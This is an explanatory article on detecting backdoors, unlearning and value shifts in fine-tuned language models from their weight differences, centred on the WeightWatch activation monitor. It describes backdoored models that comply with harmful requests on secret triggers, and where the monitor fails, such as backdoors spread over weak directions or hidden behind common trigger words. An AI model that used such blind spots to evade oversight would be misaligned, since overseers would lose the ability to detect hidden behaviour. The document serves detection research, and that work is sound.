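# Detecting shifts in a language model's learned values from the change in its weights

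## What fine-tuning does to the weights and how the change is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and a model often has a few hundred matrices. As it processes text, the model also computes activations, which are temporary lists of numbers, or vectors, that depend on the input. Much of the computation consists of multiplying activations by weight matrices. A layer with weight matrix $W$ takes in an activation vector $a$ and outputs $Wa$.

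Developers rarely stop after the first long round of training on general text. They fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further on a smaller or more specific set of data, such as sample conversations or computer code. Other people then download the result and fine-tune it again for purposes of their own. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in the matrices but normally leaves their layout alone, so the old and new matrices line up entry by entry and anyone who has both can subtract:

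$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study, and it may already have been extensively fine-tuned.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the fact that the layer is linear, so when the old and new layers receive the same activation $a$, their outputs differ by exactly $\Delta W a$. This holds for only one layer at a time, because the two models' activations differ after the first altered layer, and there are nonlinear steps between the matrix multiplications. So although $\Delta W$ records exactly how training changed every weight, nobody can work out the model's new behaviour from it by simple arithmetic, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

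### Why look at the weights at all

It is often impossible to learn what fine-tuning did to a model by reading its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the large AI developers each year, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Further downstream, there are too many models to read the data for each one. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted 447,457 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library, in early 2025. That was more than 99% of the base and fine-tuned models in their count, and they thought it an underestimate because many uploads lack a proper description. Even when the data is available, reading it may not show what the model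 learned, because training on narrow bad data can produce broad bad behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

The other obvious approach is to test the model, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that the space of possible inputs is practically unbounded, so a finite benchmark shows symptoms without establishing their cause. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to try it. Paul (2026) adds in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* that behavioural tests are slow, expensive and can be gamed.

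The weight difference $\Delta W$ contains everything fine-tuning changed in the model, including changes nobody thought to test for. But computing it requires both sets of weights, so for a closed commercial model, usually only the developer can do it. $\Delta W$ is also hard to interpret, because it consists of billions of small, unlabeled numbers.

### What counts as a shift in values

A model's learned values are the broad behavioural dispositions that training gave it, such as refusing to help with harm or flattering the user. These dispositions hold across many situations, so a single rude answer is not a value. The definition takes no position on whether the model cares about anything.

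Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift using a metric $B$ that scores the behaviour of interest. A shift has occurred if $|B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}})|$, the difference between the two models' scores, exceeds a threshold chosen for the purpose. In their hypothetical example, a medical assistant should tell users with urgent symptoms to call for help. It does so 85% of the time at first, 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts, and 20% after a further intervention. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the fall counts as a shift.

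The further intervention in that example is a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. This involves no training, so the weight difference for that step is zero even though the behaviour collapses. Conversely, any fine-tuning changes some weights, but much of it leaves the dispositions people worry about unchanged. Inspecting weights can therefore detect only shifts that came from training, and a claim about values based on $\Delta W$ still needs to be checked against a behavioural measurement.

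Someone monitoring fine-tuned models might want to know any of four things:

- whether a disposition changed at all;
- what kind of change it was;
- how severe it is;
- which training data caused it.

A method can answer one of these questions and be useless for the others. A detector might flag a model as unusual without showing whether it has become more sycophantic or only learned Finnish. An auditor who knows that a model now flatters people still has to find the training examples responsible before anyone can retrain it properly. Paul tests the first three questions separately, using a different statistic for severity than for the other two. It helps to check which of the four questions each result in this field addresses.

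### LoRA: a weight difference that comes ready-made

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which for GPT-3, with its 175 billion, meant storing a complete new copy of the model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. They left the original matrix $W_0$ frozen and trained two thin matrices beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the trainer picks. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W_0$ but has at most $r$ independent directions. A square attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 on a side and holds about 151 million numbers, while at $r = 4$ the two thin matrices together hold 98,304. Training starts with $A$ random and $B$ all zeros, so $\Delta W$ starts at zero. The method also multiplies the product by a constant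 $\alpha/r$, and anyone computing $\Delta W$ from a downloaded adapter has to include this constant to get the size of $\Delta W$ right.

Applied to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, the method shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.4% with the smaller of two adapters and 73.8% with full fine-tuning. An adapter of rank 1 also reached 73.4%. Hu and colleagues did not expect such a small rank to work for every task, and gave learning a new language as a likely exception.

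A LoRA adapter is the weight difference $\Delta W$, already separated from the base model and small enough to analyse on a laptop. The trainer chooses the adapter's rank before training, so an inspector can't infer anything about what the model learned from the fact that $\Delta W$ has rank 8.

### Adding and subtracting behaviour

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that weight differences can be used to make new models. The paper treats all of a model's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and defines the task vector $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights. It makes new models by the rule $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Starting from the pre-trained weights, $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative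 $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

The most relevant experiment in "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" concerned toxic language. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector (the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights) from the original model reduced toxic outputs to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced toxic outputs to 1.8%. As a control, the researchers added a random vector of the same size as the task vector, which left toxicity at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4.

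The change to the weights made the model less toxic because of its direction, since an equally large change in a random direction did nothing. This is causal evidence, because the experimenters changed the weights and then observed the effect on behaviour. Task vectors could also be added together. In image classifiers, adding the vectors for two tasks gave one model that kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate models, each fine-tuned for one task. Vectors for different tasks were mostly close to orthogonal (their cosine similarity was near zero), and their similarity was highest where the tasks had something in common, such as reading digits.

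These experiments covered only models that shared an architecture and a starting point. The arithmetic is also an approximation of what a non-linear network does. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding weight differences can produce behaviour that a linear picture does not predict. Subtracting a "toxicity vector" from a model is useful, but it is far from proof that toxicity occupies a single direction in the weights.

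### How small the changes are

The size of a weight difference is usually measured relative to the original weights, as $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert W \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is the length of the matrix when treated as one long vector.

Several groups have measured this change or something closely related. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) and *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) both compare publicly released base models with their "instruct" versions, which developers have trained to follow instructions. Altaf also examines the training stages of one model, OLMo 2 1B, separately: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers; DPO, where it learns to prefer one of two answers;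 and reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores given to its own attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same kind of figure for two reinforcement learning runs.

| Training | Model | Change relative to the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | eight pairs, 0.5 to 8 billion weights | 0.6% (Mistral-7B) to 15.6% (Llama-3.2-1B) | Wang |
| Base to instruct | seven pairs, up to 8 billion weights | 1% to 13% | Altaf |
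| Supervised stage only | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | Altaf |
| DPO stage; reinforcement learning stage | OLMo 2 1B | under 0.5% each | Altaf |
| Reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning | a 14-billion-weight model | about 0.11% | *What Broke & Why* |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | a 32-billion-weight model | about 0.015% | *What Broke & Why* |
| LoRA, one attention matrix | GPT-3 | 11% at rank 4, 6% at rank 64 | Hu and colleagues |

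The size of the weight change varies widely, but reinforcement learning consistently produces the smallest changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning from the same starting models. By the ratio it uses, supervised fine-tuning changed Qwen2.5-32B about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about seven times as much. The largest changes occur in specialist models that have had long further training on code or mathematics, where Altaf found changes about as large as the weights themselves.

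Changes this small can be lost to rounding. Most released models store weights in a format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so an update smaller than half a unit in the last digit vanishes. This complicates a well-known finding by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, they compared released checkpoints and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO), against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Altaf's first supervised runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, left 77% to 98% of them unchanged purely because of rounding. The count also depends on the threshold for calling a weight changed. In the runs behind *What Broke & Why*, no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of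 its matrix. When Mukherjee and colleagues retrained with only the changed weights free to move, the result scored as well as the original or better, so those weights do seem to account for the effect. It is less clear how much of the lack of change in the other weights is due to reinforcement learning and how much to rounding.

Across Wang's eight model pairs, larger weight changes went with larger gains on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.82). This is weak evidence, because there are only eight pairs and they also differ in architecture and training recipe. The size of the change alone also doesn't show what a model gained or lost.

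### Size, shape and direction

More informative measures come from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the right singular vector $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along the left singular vector $u_i$. Paul helpfully sorts the common measures into three groups.

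Size:

- Frobenius norm, the total: $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, the same number as before.
- Spectral norm, the largest effect on any input of length one: $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2 = \sigma_1$.

Shape, meaning how evenly the change is spread over its directions:

- Stable rank: $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 / \lVert \Delta W \rVert_2^2$. It equals 1 if a single direction does everything and $n$ if $n$ directions contribute equally.
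- Singular-value entropy: $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the effective rank.

Direction:

- Cosine similarity between two changes: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both Frobenius norms. The result runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction).

A two-by-two example shows why the third group matters. Take

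$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have Frobenius norm $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ and singular values 4 and 3, which give spectral norm 4, stable rank $25/16 \approx 1.56$, entropy 0.68 and effective rank 1.98. No measure of size or shape can distinguish them. But their cosine similarity is 0, because wherever one has a nonzero entry, the other has a zero.

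Suppose the input $(1, 0)$ represents a harmful request, and that raising the first output number increases refusal while raising the second increases flattery. On a harmful request, $\Delta W_1$ adds $(3, 0)$ to the output, which increases refusal, and $\Delta W_2$ adds $(0, 4)$, which increases flattery.

In both matrices in the example, the output direction for the singular value 4 is $(0, 1)$, and the one for 3 is $(1, 0)$. The matrices differ only in which input triggers which output, so a monitor that compared only left singular vectors, as some do, would find a perfect match.

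Altaf ran what amounts to the same example on a real model. He took the difference between Qwen3-0.6B and its instruct version, kept every singular value, replaced the directions with random ones, and added the result to the base model. By every measure of size and shape this was the genuine update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the genuine update produces an instruct model that scores 64.5%. (The random vector that Ilharco and colleagues added to GPT-2 did no such damage, probably because it was smaller relative to the weights.)

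Measures of shape are also hard to interpret without a comparison. A random $m \times n$ matrix has a stable rank of about $mn/(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2$, which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square. Altaf fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that the change had an average stable rank of 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for a random matrix, so it was far more concentrated than noise. But if rank is measured by counting the singular values above 1% of the largest, the same change scores 97% and noise scores 99.6%, which makes the change look almost random. Both results are correct, because the change has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The concentration does not indicate whether values changed, since the stable rank was similarly low after training on Wikipedia (9.3%) and Python code (9.4%), and lowest after training on text with its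 words in scrambled order (4.2%).

Direction did better in a harder test. Altaf trained the same model by DPO on real human-style preferences, and again on the same pairs with a random half reversed, so that there was no net preference to learn. Stable rank hardly differed (5.3% and 5.5%). The overlap between the main left singular directions hardly differed either. This measure ignores sign, so a change and its exact opposite overlap perfectly. The signed cosine separated real from scrambled preferences: it was 0.084 between two runs on real preferences, and 0.040 and 0.001 between those runs and the scrambled one. Even small cosines can be meaningful here, because two random matrices with a million entries each typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. However, the runs shared some of their training pairs, which accounts for part of the agreement, and Altaf made only one scrambled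 run on one model.

All of these measures assume that subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives a meaningful result. Wang shuffled the internal neurons of one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B in a way that leaves its output unchanged, and the cosine between that block's weights and those of the instruct version dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. Two models can therefore behave identically even when the cosine between their weights is near zero. $\Delta W$ is meaningful only because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps each neuron in its place. Checking this takes one line of code, but it is easy to skip. When Altaf compared the released OLMo 2 1B supervised checkpoint with the main release of its supposed base model, the cosine between their weights was 0.00. The real parent was a checkpoint published on a side branch, with a cosine of 0.995. Stable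 rank alone would not have revealed the error, since it was 7.7% of the maximum for the difference from the wrong parent and 8.0% for the true update.

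## WeightWatch and the largest directions of change

The direction of a weight change is more informative than its size or shape, but a single change has many directions. A full fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, can alter each block's output along 4,096 of them. WeightWatch, a method developed by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses only the few directions that fine-tuning changed most, and raises an alarm when the running model's activations align unusually well with one of them. They tested it on models with backdoors, models whose developers had tried to remove their knowledge of a subject, and three ordinary chat models.

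### From the weights to an alarm

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector of activations, and every layer adds to this vector twice. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block adds the result of processing the token's own vector further. The last matrix in each block produces the vector that the block adds. WeightWatch uses only these two matrices in each layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection.

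1. Subtract the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned version, which gives $\Delta W$.
2. Take the SVD of each $\Delta W$ and keep the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on a large set of ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between every token's running vector and each of the layer's 40 directions. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction. This step is the calibration.
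4. Do the same for every new conversation. If any token falls outside the range for any direction by more than 0.01, flag the conversation and widen the range to include the new value.

As an invented example, if one direction's cosine stayed between −0.11 and 0.16 throughout calibration, a token at 0.34 or −0.30 in a new conversation would set off the alarm. The alarm covers both ends of the range because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Flipping $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ unchanged, so a new behaviour can show up at either end. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own because the model reacts differently to the two. They leave out the last three layers, which caused numerical problems in early experiments.

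Steps 1 and 2 find the directions from the weights alone, without any text. But WeightWatch can raise an alarm only while the model is running, so it never reports a backdoor if nobody types the trigger. It is therefore mostly useful to someone who operates a model and sees its traffic, and much less useful to someone who wants to check a downloaded file before running it. A second use of the same trigger may also go undetected, because step 4 widens the range after the first. The tests below count detections on first appearance.

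There is a reason to expect the largest directions to have something to do with new behaviour. A direction's singular value sets how hard the altered block can push the running vector along it, and a backdoor that reliably overrides a model's normal behaviour presumably needs a hard push somewhere. Zhong and Raghunathan also work out an extreme case, in which training repeats a single input $v$ over and over. Each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g_t v^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. After $T$ steps the total is

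$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big) v^{\top}$$

which has only one direction, however long the training lasts. Real fine-tuning uses thousands of different inputs, so this is only an intuition. But a trigger that appears in every poisoned example is somewhat like a repeated input.

One example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger string. The twelfth largest direction of change in an early layer's attention matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of activations, also separated them when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger. It failed with only 10 such prompts, and real traffic might contain none. Because the useful direction ranked only twelfth, the order of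 the singular values is a poor guide to which direction matters.

### How many false alarms to expect

The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a detector flags. In WeightWatch, this rate depends on how many conversations the ranges already cover. Zhong and Raghunathan prove a simple bound on the rate.

Take one direction, and suppose that the ranges cover $n-1$ harmless conversations. A new harmless conversation breaks the upper limit only if its highest cosine is the highest of all $n$. If all the conversations come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to hold the record, so the chance is $1/n$. The lower limit adds another $1/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances:

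$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le t\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has $t = 32 \times 2 \times 20 = 1{,}280$ directions, so the bound is $2{,}560/n$. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1%, an operator would need 256,000 harmless conversations. The settings that Zhong and Raghunathan use would require even more. They drop three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions, but each direction has two ranges, so the bound rises to $4{,}640/n$ and the operator would need 464,000 conversations.

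The measured rates are much lower than the bound. In the backdoor tests, calibration used about 45,000 conversations, for which the simple form of the bound allows a rate of 5.7%. The monitor flagged between 0.2% and about 1% of the harmless conversations that came next. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a million conversations, the rate fell roughly as the theory predicts but lay between $200/n$ and $500/n$, so it would reach 1% after 20,000 to 50,000 conversations. The rates are probably lower partly because one odd conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once, while the bound counts every range separately. The margin of 0.01 in step 4 also lowers them.

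The proof assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones. If a service suddenly gains users who write in a new language, it may get a burst of false alarms that the bound does not cover. As a partial check, Zhong and Raghunathan ran the backdoored models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and the monitor flagged fewer than 0.4% of the questions.

If a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them contain a trigger, the monitor, at a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch those ten. More calibration reduces the number of false alarms, but it also widens the ranges, which makes it easier for a triggered conversation to stay inside them.

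### Results on backdoors

The main test used models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The LoRA models came from BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoored models. Five more came from a competition whose organisers had planted backdoors by poisoning the human feedback used in reinforcement learning, with an algorithm known as PPO. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the full fine-tunes themselves. Calibration used two public sets of chatbot conversations, WildChat and UltraChat. The first version of the paper gave these results:

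| Training | Trigger | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one nonsense word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
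| Full fine-tuning | one nonsense word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned PPO | a secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The difference between the two middle columns matters because a flag after the prompt lets the operator block the request before the model answers, while a flag during the reply may come after the user has read some of it.

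WeightWatch did badly on one LoRA model, whose backdoor could be triggered by any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that "2024" and "OpenAI" were so common in the calibration conversations that the ranges already included the backdoor. They repeated the training with three nonsense words as triggers. The share flagged after the prompt rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the problem.

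On the five PPO models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with two other detectors, each set to flag at most 2% of harmless chat. BEAT, which needs no access to the weights, tests whether adding the suspicious text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. It caught 0%, 0%, 1%, 0% and 17% of the triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught 98.7% on one model and 100% on the other four. This is a harsh test of BEAT, whose developers measured false positives on 100 short prompts. WildChat contains jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and requests such as "summarise the passage above", which also stop a model from refusing when placed after a harmful request. Under a strict limit on false positives, BEAT can't distinguish these prompts from ones that contain a backdoor trigger.

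The other detector, a simple one the researchers designed themselves, runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and measures how far apart their activations are at the middle layer. It caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two models but only 12%, 52% and 20% on the other three. On the third model, it flagged harmful prompts less often with the trigger (12%) than without it (72%), the reverse of what it was meant to do. These models had learned both to refuse harmful prompts and to comply when the trigger was present, and either behavior can produce a large difference in activations. Measuring only the size of that difference doesn't distinguish the two behaviors, but measuring separate directions can.

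Subtracting the base model's weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the SVD of the fine-tuned weights instead of the change in weights, they still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models, but on another they caught 7% at a false positive rate of nearly 10%, no better than flagging prompts at random.

Each of these models had one obvious backdoor, and nobody had tried to hide it from WeightWatch. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method is not adversarially robust.

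### Why full fine-tunes are harder

Much of the weakness in the full fine-tuning results came from how Zhong and Raghunathan had trained the models. Their averages covered checkpoints from steps 100 to 500, but the backdoor took hold only at about step 250. Over the checkpoints from step 300 onwards, the monitor flagged 72% of replies for the two-word trigger instead of 56%, and 80% for the either-word trigger instead of 73%. The results were also unstable. In one training run, the share flagged fell from 79% at step 300 to 17% at step 400, then rose to 41% at step 500.

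In the revised paper, the full fine-tunes score 93% to 100%, and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the earlier figures to models that had become incoherent. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, may have caused this. It peaked at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ in the first version. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a twentieth of that, to train a similar backdoor with what they describe as the recipe from "Watch the Weights". The revised text gives 93% to 100% as the range for all the backdoors, but the LoRA model with three alternative triggers is still at 67%.

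WeightWatch is also likely to have trouble with full fine-tunes, because it watches only the top 20 singular vectors of each $\Delta W$. Those cover the entire change in BackdoorLLM's adapters, which have rank 8 and so change at most 8 directions per matrix. In a full fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, 20 directions are less than half a percent of the 4,096 available. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a full fine-tune can spread its change over many directions, and Altaf's small model had a long tail of weak ones. WeightWatch would miss a backdoor in that tail. Even when the monitor watched every direction of the LoRA adapter with three alternative triggers, it missed a third of the replies, so the triggered activations in those replies must have stayed inside the normal ranges.

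Whether a backdoor reaches the top 20 also depends on what else the model learned. Half of the examples in Zhong and Raghunathan's full fine-tunes contained a trigger. In the backdoored models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the poisoned share was between 20% and 50%. A real attacker might slip a few hundred poisoned examples into a large, otherwise useful dataset. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the largest directions would then mostly reflect the useful examples. They did not test smaller poisoned shares, which seems to be the most important gap in the evidence on backdoors.

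Some of the largest directions may not come from the new data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked all the tokens in a small model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on them. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.78. Fine-tuning evidently tends to amplify directions that were already prominent in the base model. These directions need not cause false alarms in WeightWatch, because ordinary conversations will give them a wide normal range, but they could take up places in the top 20.

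To fix this, Khilar measured how far each token's score lies from its average over a few harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was a piece of the real trigger. The hidden behaviour in these models was agreeing with a user's wrong answer, which is close to flattery. The method recovers the trigger, not the behaviour. Resetting all the weights the method used to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so those weights contain a trace of the backdoor, but most of the mechanism seems to be elsewhere.

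### Erased subjects

Unlearning is fine-tuning that tries to remove knowledge or an ability from a model. It produces a broader change than a backdoor because a whole subject triggers it, rather than a fixed string. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three public models. They calibrated each on about 30,000 UltraChat conversations, using a language model to filter out those on the erased subject, and then asked about that subject.

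- On a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the monitor flagged 91% of conversations by the end of the reply, with 1.8% false positives.
- On Zephyr-RMU, whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, it flagged 36%, with 0.7% false positives.
- On the Circuit Breaker model, whose training disrupts its internal processing of harmful content, it flagged 95%, with 0.9% false positives.

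The filtering makes this test easier than it looks, since a question about Harry Potter might stand out only because the calibration conversations never mention him, regardless of the fine-tuning. The MMLU results count against this explanation, because the monitor flagged less than 1% of the questions even though they cover many subjects. But these are short exam questions. A better control would be to filter a subject that the fine-tuning had not touched out of the calibration conversations and then ask about it.

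The same directions can partly undo the unlearning, which Zhong and Raghunathan present as a risk of publishing the method.

### Auditing three chat models

WeightWatch can also help someone who has no particular suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and, for each direction, kept the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines, which came to roughly 5,000 per model. If a direction represents something the model learned in fine-tuning, the conversations at its extremes should have it in common.

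The extremes of all three models included many jailbreak attempts, which Zhong and Raghunathan think reflects the models' safety training. Other subjects differed between the models. Requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, were common in OLMo's extremes, 1.6% of which contained the word "Midjourney", compared with 1.0% of Qwen's and 0.5% of Llama's. Llama's extremes mentioned equations about twice as often as the others. Qwen's were the most multilingual, and 43% of them were in English, compared with 59% of OLMo's and 63% of Llama's.

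Some of these findings are stronger than others. The word "marketing" appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extremes and 1.6% of Llama's, which Zhong and Raghunathan took as a sign of marketing material in the fine-tuning data. But it also appeared in 1.4% to 1.8% of the extremes from the three unlearned models, which suggests that people often ask chatbots about marketing. The "Midjourney" finding is stronger because the word appeared in at most 0.2% of the unlearned models' extremes. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the unlearned models on fewer conversations, so these comparisons are rough. The evidence for Chinese ideology in Qwen is weak. It rests partly on the Chinese word for "socialism", which appeared in 15 of Qwen's extremes but also in 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's.

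OLMo's developers publish its fine-tuning data, so the results for OLMo can be checked against it. Zhong and Raghunathan first traced the Midjourney and marketing conversations to ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations used in OLMo's training. For the revised paper, they had a language model write a short description of each direction, which gave about 1,000 descriptions for OLMo. They then counted how many descriptions concerned each of nine topics. Another language model estimated how common the same topics were in a sample of 3,000 training examples.

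| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of DPO data | OLMo directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 7.7% | 4.8% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.6% | 7.3% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Poems | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

A topic's share of the supervised data only loosely matches its number of directions. Some topics fit the pattern, such as translation, which is common and has the most directions, and Chinese ideology, which is rare and has none. But politics has no directions although it makes up 3.7% of the supervised data, and marketing, a prominent finding of the first version, has only two. Refusals are much rarer than marketing but have eight times as many directions. The rank correlation between the supervised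 shares and the direction counts is about 0.45, which means little with only nine topics. The smallest shares are also very uncertain, since 0.1% of the sample is three or four examples.

One would expect this mismatch if the directions reflect what the model had to learn. A base model has already seen a lot of text about politics and marketing, so more examples may hardly change its weights. It has rarely seen an assistant refuse a request, so examples of refusal may change them more. The largest directions may therefore be a better guide to new behaviour than to the contents of the training data, and estimating the mix of the data requires other methods. However, this explanation is post hoc, and the OLMo check was not designed to test it.

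### Dispositions instead of triggers

Most of this evidence concerns conditions that an input either meets or does not, such as containing a secret word or asking about Harry Potter. Learned values, by contrast, affect the model's behaviour across many situations, and WeightWatch can miss a change that is present in all of them. It sets its normal ranges by running the fine-tuned model, then compares each conversation with those ranges and never with the base model's behaviour. If fine-tuning made a model flatter everyone slightly more, the flattery would be present throughout the calibration and would count as normal.

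The audit is better suited to this because it looks for what the directions have in common instead of relying on outliers. But as Zhong and Raghunathan state, it finds only behaviour that the calibration conversations bring out. If none of them gives the model an occasion to deceive someone, no extreme will show deception. The descriptions of the directions also contain little that resembles a value. Refusal appears in 1.6% of them for OLMo and 5.7% for both Qwen and Llama, while words like "moral" and "ethical" appear at most once per model. Lists and bullet points appear in 6% to 7.5%. Instruction training teaches a model a lot about format, and many of the largest directions reflect this.

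Even a direction that clearly concerns refusal does not show which way the model moved. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this when they read the same kind of singular vectors as words. They took the top four from each matrix of backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, estimated how the later layers would transform each vector, and listed the words that it would make more or less likely. This requires no triggered input, which removes one of WeightWatch's main limitations. In five of six backdoored models, a word for the hidden behaviour came within the top seven of about 72,600 candidates. (The score needs someone to choose the right words in advance, so it measures how readable the directions are and is not a working detector.)

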